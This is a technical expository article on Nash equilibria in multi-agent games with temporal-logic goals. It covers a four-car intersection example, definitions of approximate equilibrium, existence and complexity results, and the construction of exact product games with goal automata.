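# Nash equilibria over path policies in multi-agent games with temporal-logic goals, and when they hold in the full environment

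## The setting: several agents, temporal goals and a simplified game

Games with temporal-logic goals model several agents acting in a shared environment, where each agent's goal concerns how events unfold over time, such as reaching the exit and never colliding. The agents may be vehicles, robots or programs. Their goals can conflict, so game theorists look for a Nash equilibrium, a joint plan in which no agent can improve its own prospects by changing only its own part. Finding one in a realistic environment usually takes too much computation, so most methods solve a smaller game and apply its solution to the full environment. Whether the solution is still an equilibrium there depends on what the smaller game left out.

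### The concurrent game

The underlying model is the concurrent game, which machine learning papers usually call a Markov game. It has a finite set S of states, an initial state, a finite set of actions for each of n agents, and a horizon H, the number of steps after which play stops. At each step, all agents choose actions at the same time, forming a joint action a, and the game moves from the current state s to a next state s′ with probability P(s′ | s, a). A trajectory is the sequence of states and joint actions in one run. A policy gives an agent's next action, or a probability for each action, based on the trajectory so far, and a joint policy consists of one policy per agent. The environment is the full concurrent game in which the agents act, as opposed to any simplified version of it.

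*Specification-Guided Learning of Nash Equilibria with High Social Welfare* (Jothimurugan, Bansal and colleagues, 2022) uses an example in which four cars approach an intersection, the blue, green and orange ones from the east and the black one from the north. Each car's location is a whole number, where 1 is the intersection, 0 is one step past it, and larger numbers are farther back along the approach. The state of the game consists of the four locations. Each car can stay or move. A car that chooses to move advances one step with probability 0.95 and otherwise remains where it is, so if all four choose to move and their failures are independent, all four advance about 81% of the time.

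### Goals that are true or false of a whole run

A temporal-logic goal is a formula about a whole trajectory. It uses temporal operators to combine facts that hold or fail in a single state, such as "the green car has crossed" or "two cars have collided". The formula F p, read "eventually p", is true if p holds in at least one state of the trajectory, as in F(green has crossed). G p, read "always p", is true if p holds in every state, as in G(no collision). The formula p U q, read "p until q", is true if q holds in some state and p holds in every state before it. For example, (black has not crossed) U (green has crossed) means that the green car crosses ahead of the black one.

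*Learning Rational Strategies for Temporal Objectives in Multi-Agent Systems* (Adalat, Hamel-De le Court and Belardinelli, 2026) applies these rules to runs of finite length, so a collision that would have happened one step after the horizon does not violate G(no collision). An until-goal fails if its second condition never comes true during the run, so a green car that never moves has not "crossed before the black car", even if the black car never moves either. *Automated Temporal Equilibrium Analysis* (Gutierrez, Najib and colleagues, 2020) uses infinite runs, the older convention in computer science, so G(no collision) there means that no collision ever happens.

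Jothimurugan and colleagues write their goals in a smaller language. Its two main constructions are "achieve b", which is true if some state of the trajectory satisfies b, and "φ ensuring b", which is true if φ is true and every state satisfies b. They correspond to F and G. The language has no until operator, but the intersection goals can be written without one. Cars never reverse, so a single state in which green is across and black is not shows that green crossed first.

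A trajectory either satisfies an agent's goal formula or does not. A car whose goal is to cross first fails if it crosses second, just as it would if it never set off. Because moves sometimes fail, the same joint policy can meet the goal on one run and miss it on the next. An agent's payoff is therefore its satisfaction probability, the chance that its goal is satisfied when every agent follows the given joint policy.

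### Four cars that cannot all succeed

These are the four goals. In the right-hand column, a colour means that the car of that colour has crossed, ¬ means "not" and ∧ means "and". Every goal also contains G(no collision).

| Car | Goal in words | Goal as a formula |
|---|---|---|
| Black | Cross before green and orange | (¬green ∧ ¬orange) U black |
| Blue | Cross before black, and keep a car length ahead of green and orange | (¬black U blue) ∧ G(a car length ahead) |
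| Green | Cross before black | ¬black U green |
| Orange | Cross before black | ¬black U orange |

The black and green cars cannot both achieve their goals, because whichever crosses first makes the other fail. The same holds for black and orange. Blue must cross before black, but black does not need to cross before blue, so both can succeed. At most two cars can therefore succeed in a run where black does, while the other three can all succeed if black fails. Social welfare, the average of the four satisfaction probabilities, is highest when green, orange and blue succeed and black fails.

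That outcome is not an equilibrium, because the black car can do better by changing only its own policy. The outcome requires black to wait while the other three cars go through, which gives it a payoff of zero. But blue's goal requires it to stay a car length ahead of green and orange, so there is always a gap behind blue. Black can drive into that gap, cross ahead of green and orange, and probably meet its goal.

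Policies depend on what has happened so far, so the other three cars can still react to the black car's move while their policies are held fixed, and perhaps they could do so in a way that makes the move pointless. To test this, Jothimurugan and colleagues had a learning algorithm play the black car, trying to raise its chance of success, against the other three acting as a team to lower it. The three could not stop the black car from gaining. The researchers' method rejected the joint policy and went on to one in which blue and black succeed while, according to an earlier workshop version of the paper, green and orange fail. Its average social welfare in their 2022 experiments was 0.49, about the 0.5 expected when two of four cars succeed.

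### Why not solve the environment itself?

Even with four cars and two actions, a computer cannot feasibly try every joint policy, because a policy must provide an action for every history, and the number of histories multiplies with each step. Jothimurugan and colleagues show that the number of deterministic joint policies is at least on the order of |A|^(|S|^(H−1)), where |A| is the number of joint actions and |S| the number of states. If every agent has at least two actions, that is at least 2^(n·|S|^(H−1)).

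Suppose there are four cars, each with five possible locations, and the game lasts ten steps. Then there are 625 states and 16 joint actions, and the exponent |S|^(H−1) is 625^9, or roughly 1.5 × 10^25. Most of the histories this counts never occur, because cars do not go backwards, but excluding them still leaves too many policies to search. A car that starts at location 4 can have any of 256 different histories after nine steps. Four such cars have about 4.3 billion joint histories, and a deterministic joint policy must choose one of 16 joint actions for each.

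Algorithms that avoid enumeration also have limits. According to the results that Gutierrez and colleagues collect, deciding whether an equilibrium exists is 2EXPTIME-complete in games without chance and with goals in standard temporal logic, so the worst-case running time grows as an exponential of an exponential of the problem's size. Typical goals are short, but the practical evidence is not much more encouraging. In October 2026 Adalat and colleagues ran Nash-Q learning, which computes an equilibrium of a small one-step game at every state it visits, on eight benchmark games. It finished only on a repeated matrix game with two players and two actions each, and was still running after 96 hours on the other seven.

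Besides its size, a game can be difficult because it has many equilibria, and a direct method may settle on a bad one. In the 2022 experiments, one baseline estimated the whole environment and solved it backwards from the last step, choosing the best available equilibrium at each stage. With five cars, it finished seven of ten runs within a day, and the equilibria it found had an average social welfare of 0.05. The search over simplified policies finished all ten runs, with an average social welfare of 0.58.

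The method simplifies that search by considering only joint policies that follow the structure of the goals. Each candidate specifies which cars succeed and in what order they reach their targets, with ties allowed. Four cars with one target each give 149 candidates (4 with a single successful car, 18 with two, 52 with three and 75 with all four). This number depends only on the goals, so a longer road would not change it. Although the method reduces the search, Jothimurugan and colleagues still use the environment to check a candidate, which takes more work as the number of states grows.

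### Transfer, and three kinds of simplification

An equilibrium of a simplified game transfers if its joint policy is also an equilibrium of the full environment, either exactly or up to a stated margin ε, the most that any agent could still gain by deviating. It can fail to transfer because a Nash equilibrium requires that no agent gain from any available alternative, and a simplified game usually contains fewer alternatives. For example, in an intersection game where the black car could only pull out in front of the blue car and crash or wait until all three other cars had passed, waiting would be its best choice, and "everyone but black succeeds" would be an equilibrium. In the full environment, the black car could do better by using the gap behind the blue car, so this would no longer be an equilibrium.

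A simplified game can also miss an equilibrium that the environment has. Jothimurugan and colleagues ran a variant in which blue no longer has to keep its distance. Three cars can then succeed in equilibrium if blue stops in the middle of the intersection until green and orange have caught up, so that no gap opens. None of the candidates in their search included that manoeuvre, and the method returned an equilibrium in which two cars succeed.

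How much can go wrong depends on the kind of simplification, and adding goal automata loses nothing. They are needed because a goal concerns the past as well as the present. Once all four cars are across, for example, every location is 0, and the state no longer shows who went first. A goal automaton is a finite-state machine that reads the trajectory and keeps the missing information. In one of the pursuit games of Adalat and colleagues, the goal is F(intruder breach) ∧ G(no collision), and the automaton has to record only whether a breach has occurred and whether a collision has already ruined the attempt. Adding the automata's states to the game's own gives the exact product game, in which success depends only on the state where play ends, and ordinary learning algorithms apply. Adalat and colleagues prove that satisfaction probabilities carry over between the original game and the product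 game in both directions. The product game has simpler goals but more states, since each agent's automaton multiplies their number.

Restricting agents to paths through subgoals reduces the intersection to 149 candidates. The restriction leaves the environment's states and probabilities unchanged but removes some of the agents' options, since an agent that can only choose between routes cannot make a manoeuvre that no route contains. These missing options cause both the false equilibrium in the imagined game and the missed equilibrium in the variant.

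Merging or estimating states changes the game's dynamics, or the agents' view of them. For example, if a game merged all states with the same order of cars, whatever the distances between them, the gap behind blue would be invisible. Merging only states that behave identically is a standard technique for single systems, but it needs care in games because, as Gutierrez and colleagues point out, two games can be equivalent in behaviour without being equivalent strategically. Their paper *Nash Equilibrium and Bisimulation Invariance* (2018) uses a model of strategies under which bisimilar games, those that behave identically in the usual formal sense, do have the same equilibria.

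When the transition probabilities are unknown, a program can estimate them by sampling, which introduces numerical error. The 2022 experiments took 1,000 samples for each state and joint action. With that many samples, an estimate of the 0.95 chance of moving will typically be off by about 0.007, which is small at one step but can build up over a long horizon. Jothimurugan and colleagues combine all three simplifications. They use paths through subgoals to propose a joint policy, then use a product with goal automata, built on estimated probabilities, to check whether any car would gain by deviating from it.

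## How Nash equilibrium is defined when goals are temporal

Checking whether a car would gain by deviating requires a measure of its payoff and a set of policies it could switch to. Researchers define both in several ways, so a joint policy that is an equilibrium under one definition may not be one under another.

### Payoffs on one run and payoffs as probabilities

In an environment without chance, deterministic policies produce one run. The Boolean definition gives an agent a payoff of 1 if this run satisfies its goal and 0 otherwise. Gutierrez, Najib and colleagues (2022), in *On the Complexity of Rational Verification*, apply this definition to infinite runs. Rajasekaran and Vardi (2021), in *Nash Equilibria in Finite-Horizon Multiagent Concurrent Games*, apply it to goals that an agent meets as soon as some finite prefix of the run satisfies them. Since a successful agent already has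 the highest possible payoff, a joint policy is a Nash equilibrium if no failing agent could have succeeded by changing only its own policy. Rajasekaran and Vardi ask, for each set of agents, whether some equilibrium lets exactly those agents succeed. A planner could use the answer to check whether the legitimate agents can all succeed while a malicious one fails and cannot improve its result.

When moves can fail or agents randomise, one joint policy σ can produce many runs. Agent i's payoff is then the probability that it meets its goal, written J_i(σ). *Rational Verification with Quantitative Probabilistic Goals* (Hyland, Gutierrez and colleagues, 2024) uses this payoff for infinite runs, and Adalat and colleagues use it for finite ones. If nothing is random, J_i is always 0 or 1, and this definition agrees with the one for a single run. With randomness, an agent that meets its goal 90%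 of the time may still gain by deviating, so an equilibrium check has to cover every agent, not only those that fail.

Learning algorithms often maximise discounted reward instead of satisfaction probability. They multiply a reward at step t by γ^t, where the discount factor γ is a little below 1. If every run lasts H steps and the reward for success comes at the end, discounting scales all payoffs by γ^H and leaves the exact equilibria unchanged. If a run stops as soon as the goal is met or lost, earlier success gives a higher discounted payoff. Adalat and colleagues show that this payoff can lie anywhere between γ^H · J_i and J_i, where J_i is agent i's satisfaction probability. With γ = 0.99 and H = 100, the lower end is about 0.37 · J_i. An equilibrium for discounted rewards then need not be one for satisfaction probabilities, but setting γ = 1 removes the difference.

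### Approximate equilibrium, exploitability and welfare

Write σ_−i for the policies of all agents except i, and (σ′_i, σ_−i) for the joint policy in which agent i alone has switched to σ′_i. The joint policy σ is an ε-Nash equilibrium if, for every agent i and every alternative policy σ′_i,

J_i(σ′_i, σ_−i) ≤ J_i(σ) + ε.

With ε = 0 this is an exact Nash equilibrium. The exploitability of σ is the largest gain that any single agent can obtain by deviating:

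Exploit(σ) = max over i of sup over σ′_i of [J_i(σ′_i, σ_−i) − J_i(σ)].

So σ is an ε-Nash equilibrium exactly when Exploit(σ) ≤ ε. Some papers instead report NashConv, the sum of the agents' largest gains, which lies between the exploitability and n times the exploitability. Adalat and colleagues treat gains below 0.05 as negligible in their experiments. Under the Boolean definition a gain is either 0 or 1, so any ε below 1 gives the same equilibria as ε = 0.

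Social welfare is the average payoff, W(σ) = (1/n) · Σ J_i(σ). Researchers use it to choose among equilibria, but it is not part of the definition of equilibrium. *The Complexity of Pure Strategy Relevant Equilibria in Concurrent Games* (Bhaduri, 2025) counts the agents that succeed, which gives the same ranking in games without chance. Gutierrez, Najib and colleagues also consider egalitarian welfare, the payoff of the worst-off agent. At the intersection, egalitarian welfare is the same for the equilibrium in which blue and black succeed and the unstable outcome in which only black fails, because at least one car fails completely in each.

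Bhaduri's other criterion is Pareto optimality, which requires that no run of the game satisfy the same agents and at least one more. The equilibrium in which blue and black succeed is Pareto optimal because neither green nor orange can succeed when black does. Its welfare is still lower than that of the unstable outcome, at about 0.5 compared with about 0.75.

### A game with no deterministic equilibrium

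In a matching game, two agents simultaneously show heads or tails in each of H rounds. Agent 1's goal is F(match) and agent 2's is G(no match). Every run satisfies exactly one of these goals, so the two payoffs add up to 1.

No pair of deterministic policies is an equilibrium. Each pair produces a single run, and one agent fails in it. If the run contains a match, agent 2 fails, but agent 1's choices are predictable, so agent 2 could have shown the opposite side in every round. If the run contains no match, agent 1 fails, but it could have matched agent 2's choice in the first round. In both cases the failing agent can raise its payoff from 0 to 1, so every deterministic joint policy has an exploitability of 1, the maximum.

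With random policies, backward induction finds an equilibrium by starting from the last round. Let v_k be agent 1's equilibrium payoff when k rounds remain and no match has occurred. If no rounds remain, agent 1 has failed, so v_0 = 0. With k rounds left, the agents face a one-round game in which agent 1 receives these payoffs:

| | Agent 2 shows heads | Agent 2 shows tails |
|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 shows heads | 1 | v_(k−1) |
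| Agent 1 shows tails | v_(k−1) | 1 |

Suppose agent 2 shows heads with probability q. Agent 1 then gets q + (1 − q)·v_(k−1) from heads and (1 − q) + q·v_(k−1) from tails. These differ by (2q − 1)(1 − v_(k−1)), which is zero only at q = 1/2. If q were anything else, agent 1 would always show the likelier side and agent 2 would want to switch. The same reasoning applies to agent 1, so both toss fair coins, and

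v_k = (1 + v_(k−1))/2.

The shortfall 1 − v_k halves with each extra round, so agent 1's payoff over H rounds is 1 − 2^(−H). For H = 3, agent 1 gets 7/8 and agent 2 gets 1/8. Every equilibrium of the game has these payoffs, because each agent can secure its own by tossing a fair coin in each round, whatever the other does.

A joint policy can have the same payoffs as an equilibrium without being one. Suppose agent 2 tosses a fair coin but agent 1 shows heads 60% of the time. The payoffs over three rounds are still 7/8 and 1/8. But agent 2 could always show tails and avoid a match with probability 0.6³ = 0.216. This would raise its payoff by 0.091, so the joint policy is a 0.1-Nash equilibrium but not a 0.05-Nash equilibrium.

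### Memory, joint deviations and threats

A definition of equilibrium must also specify what policies can depend on. Hyland and colleagues give a two-agent game with two equilibria among policies that depend only on the current state, and agent 2 succeeds with probability 0 in both. If the agents also have one bit of memory to record whether they have been in the starting state before, they can choose one action on the first visit and another on the second. This creates a third equilibrium, in which each agent succeeds with probability 1/3.

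Policies that depend only on the current state are called memoryless or, if they may be random, stationary. They are easier to analyse, but Henzinger and Thejaswini (2026), in *Algorithms for Equilibria in Concurrent Stopping Games*, object that they make a robot repeat the same action every time it returns to a place. Asadi, Brice and Thejaswini (2025), in *ε-Stationary Nash Equilibria in Multi-player Stochastic Graph Games*, defend the restriction because controllers with large memories are complicated to build, and add that designers can encode a finite memory in the states of the game.

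Limiting memory restricts the possible deviations as well as the equilibrium policies, which can make a poor policy look stable. For example, suppose a single robot must visit a depot and then a shop, both reached from the same junction. A deterministic memoryless policy turns the same way at the junction each time, so it never reaches both places. If the robot may deviate only to other such policies, no deviation helps, and each policy is an equilibrium with a payoff of 0. With one bit of memory, the robot would succeed every time.

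Nash equilibrium considers only deviations by one agent at a time. In *Equilibria in Multiplayer Graph Games*, Brice (2025) describes two people who can sign a document in turn and earn money only if both sign. If each plans never to sign, neither can gain by changing plans alone, so these plans form a Nash equilibrium in which both get nothing. They are not a strong equilibrium, from which no group can profitably deviate together, because the two could agree to sign.

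Gutierrez, Kowara and colleagues (2023), in *Cooperative Concurrent Games*, study group deviations through the core, a concept from cooperative game theory. In their basic version, a group has a reason to deviate only if it has a joint plan that benefits its members whatever the other agents then do. This condition is stricter than the one for a Nash deviation, which need only succeed against fixed policies. In the matching game with deterministic policies, neither agent has a plan that succeeds against every reply, and the two cannot both succeed. Every joint policy is therefore in the core, although none is a Nash equilibrium. The researchers also define a variant in which the other agents may respond only in ways that leave themselves no worse off than before.

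In Brice's example, the second person's threat to refuse makes the first person's signature pointless, yet once the first had signed, the second would lose money by refusing. Nash equilibrium allows such threats, so agents can deter a deviator with punishments that would damage their own goals. A subgame-perfect equilibrium excludes them by requiring the policies to form a Nash equilibrium after every possible history, including those that never occur if everyone follows the plan. In the example, only the plan in which both sign is subgame-perfect.

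### When an equilibrium exists

With a finite horizon, an equilibrium in random policies always exists. Adalat and colleagues restate this classical result for games with temporal goals, assuming finitely many states and actions, and agents that can observe the current state, each goal's progress and the time remaining. The proof generalises the calculation for the matching game. At every state and remaining time, the agents face a one-round game whose payoffs are the values already computed for the next step, and Nash's theorem guarantees that this game has an equilibrium in random actions. Because the construction covers every state, the resulting equilibrium is subgame-perfect.

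The theorem does not guarantee any agent a high payoff. In one of the pursuit games of Adalat and colleagues, a guard must catch an intruder with probability at least 0.3, but the intruder can hold that probability to about 0.13. In any 0.05-Nash equilibrium the guard's payoff is at most about 0.18, since otherwise the intruder would gain more than 0.05 by switching to its best defence. Training therefore cannot produce a 0.05-Nash equilibrium that meets the guard's requirement.

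Without a horizon, an exact equilibrium may not exist. Suppose agent 1 is hiding near its home and agent 2 has one snowball. Agent 1's goal is F(home) and agent 2's is G(not home). In each round, agent 1 runs or stays hidden while agent 2 throws or waits. Agent 1 gets home if it runs while agent 2 waits, or if agent 2 uses up the snowball while agent 1 is hidden. Agent 1 fails if it runs just as agent 2 throws. If agent 1 hides and agent 2 waits, they play another round.

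With k rounds left, backward induction gives agent 1 a probability v_k = 1/(2 − v_(k−1)) = k/(k + 1) of getting home, and agent 1 runs in that round with probability 1/(k + 1). With nine rounds, it gets home 90% of the time. As the number of rounds grows, its payoff approaches 1 and its chance of running in the first round approaches 0.

In the unlimited game, agent 1 can run with a small probability δ in each round and get home with probability at least 1 − δ, whatever agent 2 does. An exact equilibrium would therefore have to give agent 1 a payoff of 1, since otherwise it could gain by choosing a small enough δ. But no policy guarantees agent 1 a payoff of 1, because agent 2 can wait forever if agent 1 never runs and can throw in any round where agent 1 might run. The game therefore has no exact Nash equilibrium, although it has an ε-Nash equilibrium for every ε > 0.

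The difficulty arises when play may never end. For games that end with probability 1 whatever the agents do, Henzinger and Thejaswini give an upper bound on the probability that play continues past n steps, and this bound tends to zero as n grows. Stopping such a game after enough steps therefore changes every payoff by less than ε/2, and backward induction on the shortened game gives an ε-Nash equilibrium of the original. If every agent's goal is only to avoid certain states, an exact equilibrium always exists even when play may never end, according to *Stochastic Equilibria under Imprecise Deviations in Terminal-Reward Concurrent Games* (2016).

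It is an open question whether every n-player concurrent reachability game, in which each player's goal is to reach a target, has an ε-Nash equilibrium for every ε > 0. Chatterjee, Majumdar and Jurdziński (2004) offered a proof in *On Nash equilibria in stochastic games*, but Chatterjee later withdrew it in a note titled *Errata*. The proof relied on a continuity bound for discounted games and did not account for the bound's constant depending on the discount factor. Chatterjee wrote in the note that the result may still be true.

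Adalat and colleagues described the question as open in October 2026, and two papers from the following month are consistent with that. *Robust Optimization in Stochastic Games* (2026) reviews uniform equilibria, which remain approximately stable over every sufficiently long horizon when payoffs are long-run averages. Nicolas Vieille proved in 2000 that all finite two-player games have them, but whether they always exist for three or more players is unknown. A reachability goal can be written as a long-run average payoff by giving an agent 1 at every step after it reaches its target, so a general existence theorem would also settle the reachability question.

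*Multiplayer Stopping Games with a Conditionally Atomless Filtration* (2026) studies games in which players decide only when to stop. It proves that ε-equilibria exist whenever there are three players. For more than three, it proves this only under an extra condition, roughly that each stage brings new random information.

### The cost of finding a particular equilibrium

Designers usually want an equilibrium with a particular property, such as one in which no cars collide or at least two agents succeed. The table shows how hard it is to decide whether such an equilibrium exists. A problem in PSPACE can be solved with memory polynomial in the size of the input, though known algorithms for the hardest such problems take exponential time. An undecidable problem has no algorithm that always gives the right answer. Except in the last row, "chance" means that the environment's moves may be random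 and the horizon unlimited.

| Game and policies | Goals and required property | Cost | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| No chance, deterministic policies | Goals are deterministic automata; exactly a given set of agents succeeds | PSPACE-complete | Rajasekaran and Vardi |
| No chance, deterministic policies | Goals and property in full linear temporal logic (LTL) | 2EXPTIME-complete | Gutierrez and colleagues (2022) |
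| No chance, deterministic policies | Goals of avoiding certain states; at least a given number of agents succeed | NP-complete | Bhaduri |
| Chance, deterministic policies, unlimited memory | LTL goals; an LTL property holds with probability 1 | Undecidable with three agents | Hyland and colleagues |
| Chance, deterministic policies, no memory or bounded memory | LTL goals; an LTL property holds with probability 1 | PSPACE-complete | Hyland and colleagues |
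| Chance, random stationary policies, agents take turns | Each payoff lies within given bounds, up to ε | NP-hard; solvable by guessing and checking with an NP oracle | Asadi and colleagues |
| Chance, random policies, unlimited memory, play ends with probability 1 | Each payoff lies within given bounds, up to ε | Exponential time; PSPACE-hard | Henzinger and Thejaswini |

Part of the complexity comes from translating temporal goals into deterministic automata. The translation can increase a formula's size doubly exponentially, which accounts for much of the gap between PSPACE and 2EXPTIME. Gutierrez, Najib and colleagues show that the problem falls to PSPACE if the agents' goals belong to GR(1), a fragment of LTL for goals such as "if requests keep coming, answers keep coming". If the required property is also in GR(1) and the number of agents is fixed, the problem can be solved in polynomial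 time.

The rest of the computation is for checking deviations. For each agent that fails to achieve its goal, an algorithm must check that the others could have kept it from succeeding after any deviation. *Pure Nash Equilibria in Concurrent Deterministic Games* expresses this as a game between two players. One proposes joint actions, and the other tries to show that some agent could profitably deviate from them. If the game moves to an unexpected state, more than one agent may have been able to cause it, so, as Bhaduri explains, the proposer must keep track of a set of suspects.

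Deciding whether a game has an equilibrium with a required property is undecidable when payoffs are exact and memory is unlimited. Hyland and colleagues turn any two-counter machine, a simple model of a computer, into a three-agent game that has such an equilibrium exactly when the machine never halts. An algorithm for finding these equilibria would therefore solve the halting problem. *Mixed Nash Equilibria in Concurrent Terminal-Reward Games* (Bouyer, Markey and Stan, 2014) proves undecidability even in deterministic concurrent games, for three agents with reachability goals who can randomise. The result also applies to deciding whether some equilibrium meets a constraint on social welfare.

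Allowing a small error makes the problem easier. Henzinger and Thejaswini consider games that end with probability 1, in which the exact question is still undecidable with ten agents. Their algorithm returns yes if an exact equilibrium meets the required bounds, and no if not even an ε-Nash equilibrium meets them to within ε. In all other cases it may return either answer. The algorithm works because testing whether a joint policy is an ε-Nash equilibrium requires only each agent's payoff and the most that agent could get by deviating. It covers the possible combinations of these numbers with a fine grid.

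For stationary policies, the exact problem can be decided by solving polynomial inequalities over the real numbers. Asadi and colleagues give a five-agent game in which the only suitable exact equilibria use probabilities that are doubly exponentially small in the size of the game. Their approximate version stores such numbers in floating-point form.

A fixed horizon also makes the exact question decidable, because the game has finitely many histories and an equilibrium is a solution to a finite system of polynomial inequalities. But that system can be as large as the tree of histories, so this is of little practical help with four cars and ten steps.

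Checking whether a given joint policy is a Nash equilibrium is easier than finding an equilibrium. Hyland and colleagues show that the check is decidable for every type of policy they consider, even those for which the search is undecidable. It takes doubly exponential time in general and polynomial space for memoryless policies, and it requires knowing the environment's transition probabilities.

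## Exact products of a game with goal automata

The four-car game in the previous sections has billions of possible histories after nine steps, but the cars' positions, the time left, who crossed first and whether anyone has collided are enough to determine which goals any continuation would satisfy. An exact product game keeps these facts in its state, so agents don't need to remember the rest of the history. Adalat and colleagues give the construction for runs of finite length. They translate each goal into an automaton, run the automata side by side, add a clock, and give each agent a reward of 1 at the end if its automaton accepts the run.

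### From a formula to an automaton

A deterministic finite automaton has a finite set of states, including one starting state and some accepting states, and a rule that gives one next state for each current state and label. A label is the set of basic facts that hold in a state of the environment, such as "breach" or "breach and collision". The automaton reads the labels of a run in order, including the first state's, and accepts the run if it ends in an accepting state. The translation guarantees that the automaton accepts a run exactly when the formula is true of that run.

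The intruder's goal in the pursuit games, F(intruder breach) ∧ G(no collision), needs three automaton states: "open", "met" and "lost". The automaton starts in "open" and accepts only in "met". The table gives its next state for each label.

| Current state | No breach, no collision | Breach, no collision | Collision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open | Open | Met | Lost |
| Met | Met | Met | Lost |
| Lost | Lost | Lost | Lost |

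Suppose a run has five states, with a breach only in the third and a collision only in the fifth. The automaton moves through open, open, met, met and lost, so the intruder fails. If the run had ended one step earlier, the intruder would have succeeded. The payoff therefore has to be assigned at the end of the run, unless the environment stops as soon as a breach occurs.

Despite the doubly exponential worst case, Adalat and colleagues report that existing tools translate typical goals, which have little nesting, in milliseconds.

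### The product game

A state of the product game has three parts: the environment's state s, a list m of every agent's current automaton state, and the number t of steps taken so far. When the agents choose a joint action a, the environment moves to s′ with its usual probability P(s′ | s, a). Every automaton then updates on the label of s′, and the clock advances:

(s, m, t) → (s′, δ(m, label of s′), t + 1),

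where δ applies each automaton's rule to its own entry in the list. The run ends at t = H, or earlier if the environment has its own stopping rule. Agent i then receives 1 if its automaton is in an accepting state and 0 otherwise, and there are no other rewards. Its expected payoff is the probability of reaching the end in an accepting state, which is its satisfaction probability J_i.

One event can change several automata at once. Suppose the blue car has crossed the intersection, the black car is in the middle of it, and green and orange are well back. Blue's automaton is in "met" and the other three are in "open". If black now moves on while green and orange stay where they are, black's automaton changes to "met". Green's and orange's change to "lost", because both cars had to cross before black.

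Each car's goal needs three automaton states. With four cars, 625 environment states and ten steps, the product game has at most 625 × 3⁴ × 11 = 556,875 states, many of them unreachable. This is far fewer than the 4.3 billion joint histories, but every additional car multiplies the bound by 15 (five positions times three automaton states), so for six cars it is about 125 million. Methods based on abstract graphs avoid this growth by dropping information, whereas the product game keeps everything that affects a payoff.

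### Why equilibria carry over in both directions

Every history of the environment corresponds to exactly one history of the product game, because the labels and the number of steps determine the automaton states and the clock. Deleting them from the product history recovers the original history. Corresponding histories have the same probability, since the product game uses the environment's transition probabilities.

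A policy that depends only on the product state can therefore run in the environment, with each agent updating the automata during the run. It produces the same runs with the same probabilities, so every agent has the same payoff in both games. If one agent changes its policy in the product game, only that agent's policy changes in the environment, and its gain is the same in both. A joint policy is therefore an ε-Nash equilibrium of one game exactly when the corresponding joint policy is an ε-Nash equilibrium of the other.

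Adalat and colleagues prove this for policies that depend only on the product state x = (s, m, t), which leaves open whether an agent could gain by remembering more. In the example of the robot that had to visit a depot and a shop, a policy looked stable only because the available deviations had too little memory. This cannot happen in the product game if the opponents' policies depend only on x.

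The reason is that the chance of reaching each next state then depends only on x and on agent i's own action, however play arrived at x. The final payoff depends only on the last product state. Agent i therefore faces a Markov decision process, the standard model of a single decision-maker in a random environment. The highest satisfaction probability it can reach from x is

B_i(x) = max over a_i of Σ σ_−i(a_−i | x) · P(x′ | x, a_i, a_−i) · B_i(x′),

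where the sum runs over the opponents' actions a_−i and the next states x′, and B_i at the end of a run is the final payoff. Working backwards from the last step, the best action at each state is the same for every history that leads there. A policy that records the whole past cannot do better than B_i(x), and a deterministic policy that uses only x achieves it.

The argument no longer holds if the opponents remember more than the product state. For example, a car might block whichever driver broke an agreement three steps ago. The product state does not record who that was, so another driver's best reply may also depend on that missing information. Adding the opponents' finite memory to the state restores the argument but makes the game larger. Policies on the plain product state also cannot implement every threat. If either of two cars could have caused the same product state, an agent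 that sees only that state cannot tell which one to punish. Equilibria that depend on history in this way still exist in both games, because the histories correspond, but a search over product-state policies would not find them.

The result also requires every agent to observe the whole product state, including the other agents' automaton states. Suppose the orange car drives cautiously while it can still meet its goal and recklessly once it can't. If the green car cannot see whether orange can still meet its goal, it may need to remember earlier events to predict what orange will do. Adalat and colleagues assume full observation in their theory, but in their experiments each neural-network learner receives only its own automaton state and its view of the environment.

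The second requirement is a finite horizon, so that the automata have a last label on which to accept or reject and the backward calculation has a place to start.

### Discounting when runs end early

Exactness also requires an undiscounted final reward. When every run lasts H steps, discounting leaves the exact equilibria unchanged, but it still rescales the gains from deviating that define approximate equilibria. With γ = 0.99 and H = 100, a gain of 0.05 in discounted reward is a gain of about 0.14 in satisfaction probability.

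If runs can end early, discounting can change which policy is best. Suppose a car can take a risky route that succeeds 85% of the time after 10 steps, or a safe route that succeeds 95% of the time after 60 steps. With γ = 0.99, the risky route has a discounted value of 0.85 × 0.99¹⁰ ≈ 0.77 and the safe one 0.95 × 0.99⁶⁰ ≈ 0.52. A learner that maximises discounted reward would choose the risky route, although its satisfaction probability is 0.10 lower.

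To keep the error below a chosen ξ for every joint policy, Adalat and colleagues show that it is enough to set

γ ≥ (1 − ξ)^(1/H).

A successful run of at most H steps then keeps at least a fraction γ^H ≥ 1 − ξ of its reward. For H = 100 and ξ = 0.05, γ is about 0.9995. The two routes are then worth about 0.85 and 0.92, so the learner would choose the safe one. No smaller γ guarantees this bound for every policy, because a policy might always succeed at the last step.

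This gives a bound for equilibria too. Let D_i be agent i's discounted payoff, which lies between J_i − ξ and J_i. If σ is an ε-Nash equilibrium of the discounted game and agent i switches to σ′_i, then

J_i(σ′_i, σ_−i) ≤ D_i(σ′_i, σ_−i) + ξ ≤ D_i(σ) + ε + ξ ≤ J_i(σ) + ε + ξ.

The joint policy is therefore an (ε + ξ)-Nash equilibrium for satisfaction probabilities. The bound includes ξ only once because discounting can lower a payoff but never raise it.

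Adalat and colleagues used γ = 1 in three of their five environment families, but 0.99 in the pursuit games, where H = 100. If those runs end early, the bound allows an error of up to 0.63, which is too large to be useful.

### Goals over infinite runs

An infinite run has no last step, so an automaton needs another way to accept it. *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Temporal Logic Specifications* (Hammond, Abate and colleagues, 2021) uses Büchi automata, which accept a run if it visits accepting states infinitely often. Deterministic Büchi automata cannot express some goals, including F G p, "eventually p holds forever". The paper's automata can therefore make special jumps, which agents trigger with extra actions in the product game. For F G p, an agent jumps when it expects p to hold from then on, and if p later fails, the automaton rejects the run.

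An agent that jumps at the wrong time can lose in the product game even though the run satisfies its goal. So a joint policy's success probability is never higher in the product game than in the environment, and the two are equal if the agents time their jumps well. The correspondence is looser than for finite runs, where the agents make no choices in the automata.

Hammond and colleagues give a reward of 1 at each visit to an accepting state and apply a discount factor γ_V only at those visits. Infinitely many visits are then worth 1/(1 − γ_V), while f visits are worth (1 − γ_V^f)/(1 − γ_V). With γ_V = 0.99, ten visits are worth about 9.6 and infinitely many are worth 100. They prove that, for some γ_V close enough to 1, any joint policy that maximises a weighted sum of these values also maximises the same weighted sum of satisfaction probabilities. How close γ_V must be depends on the policies'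 success probabilities, which a learner does not know in advance.

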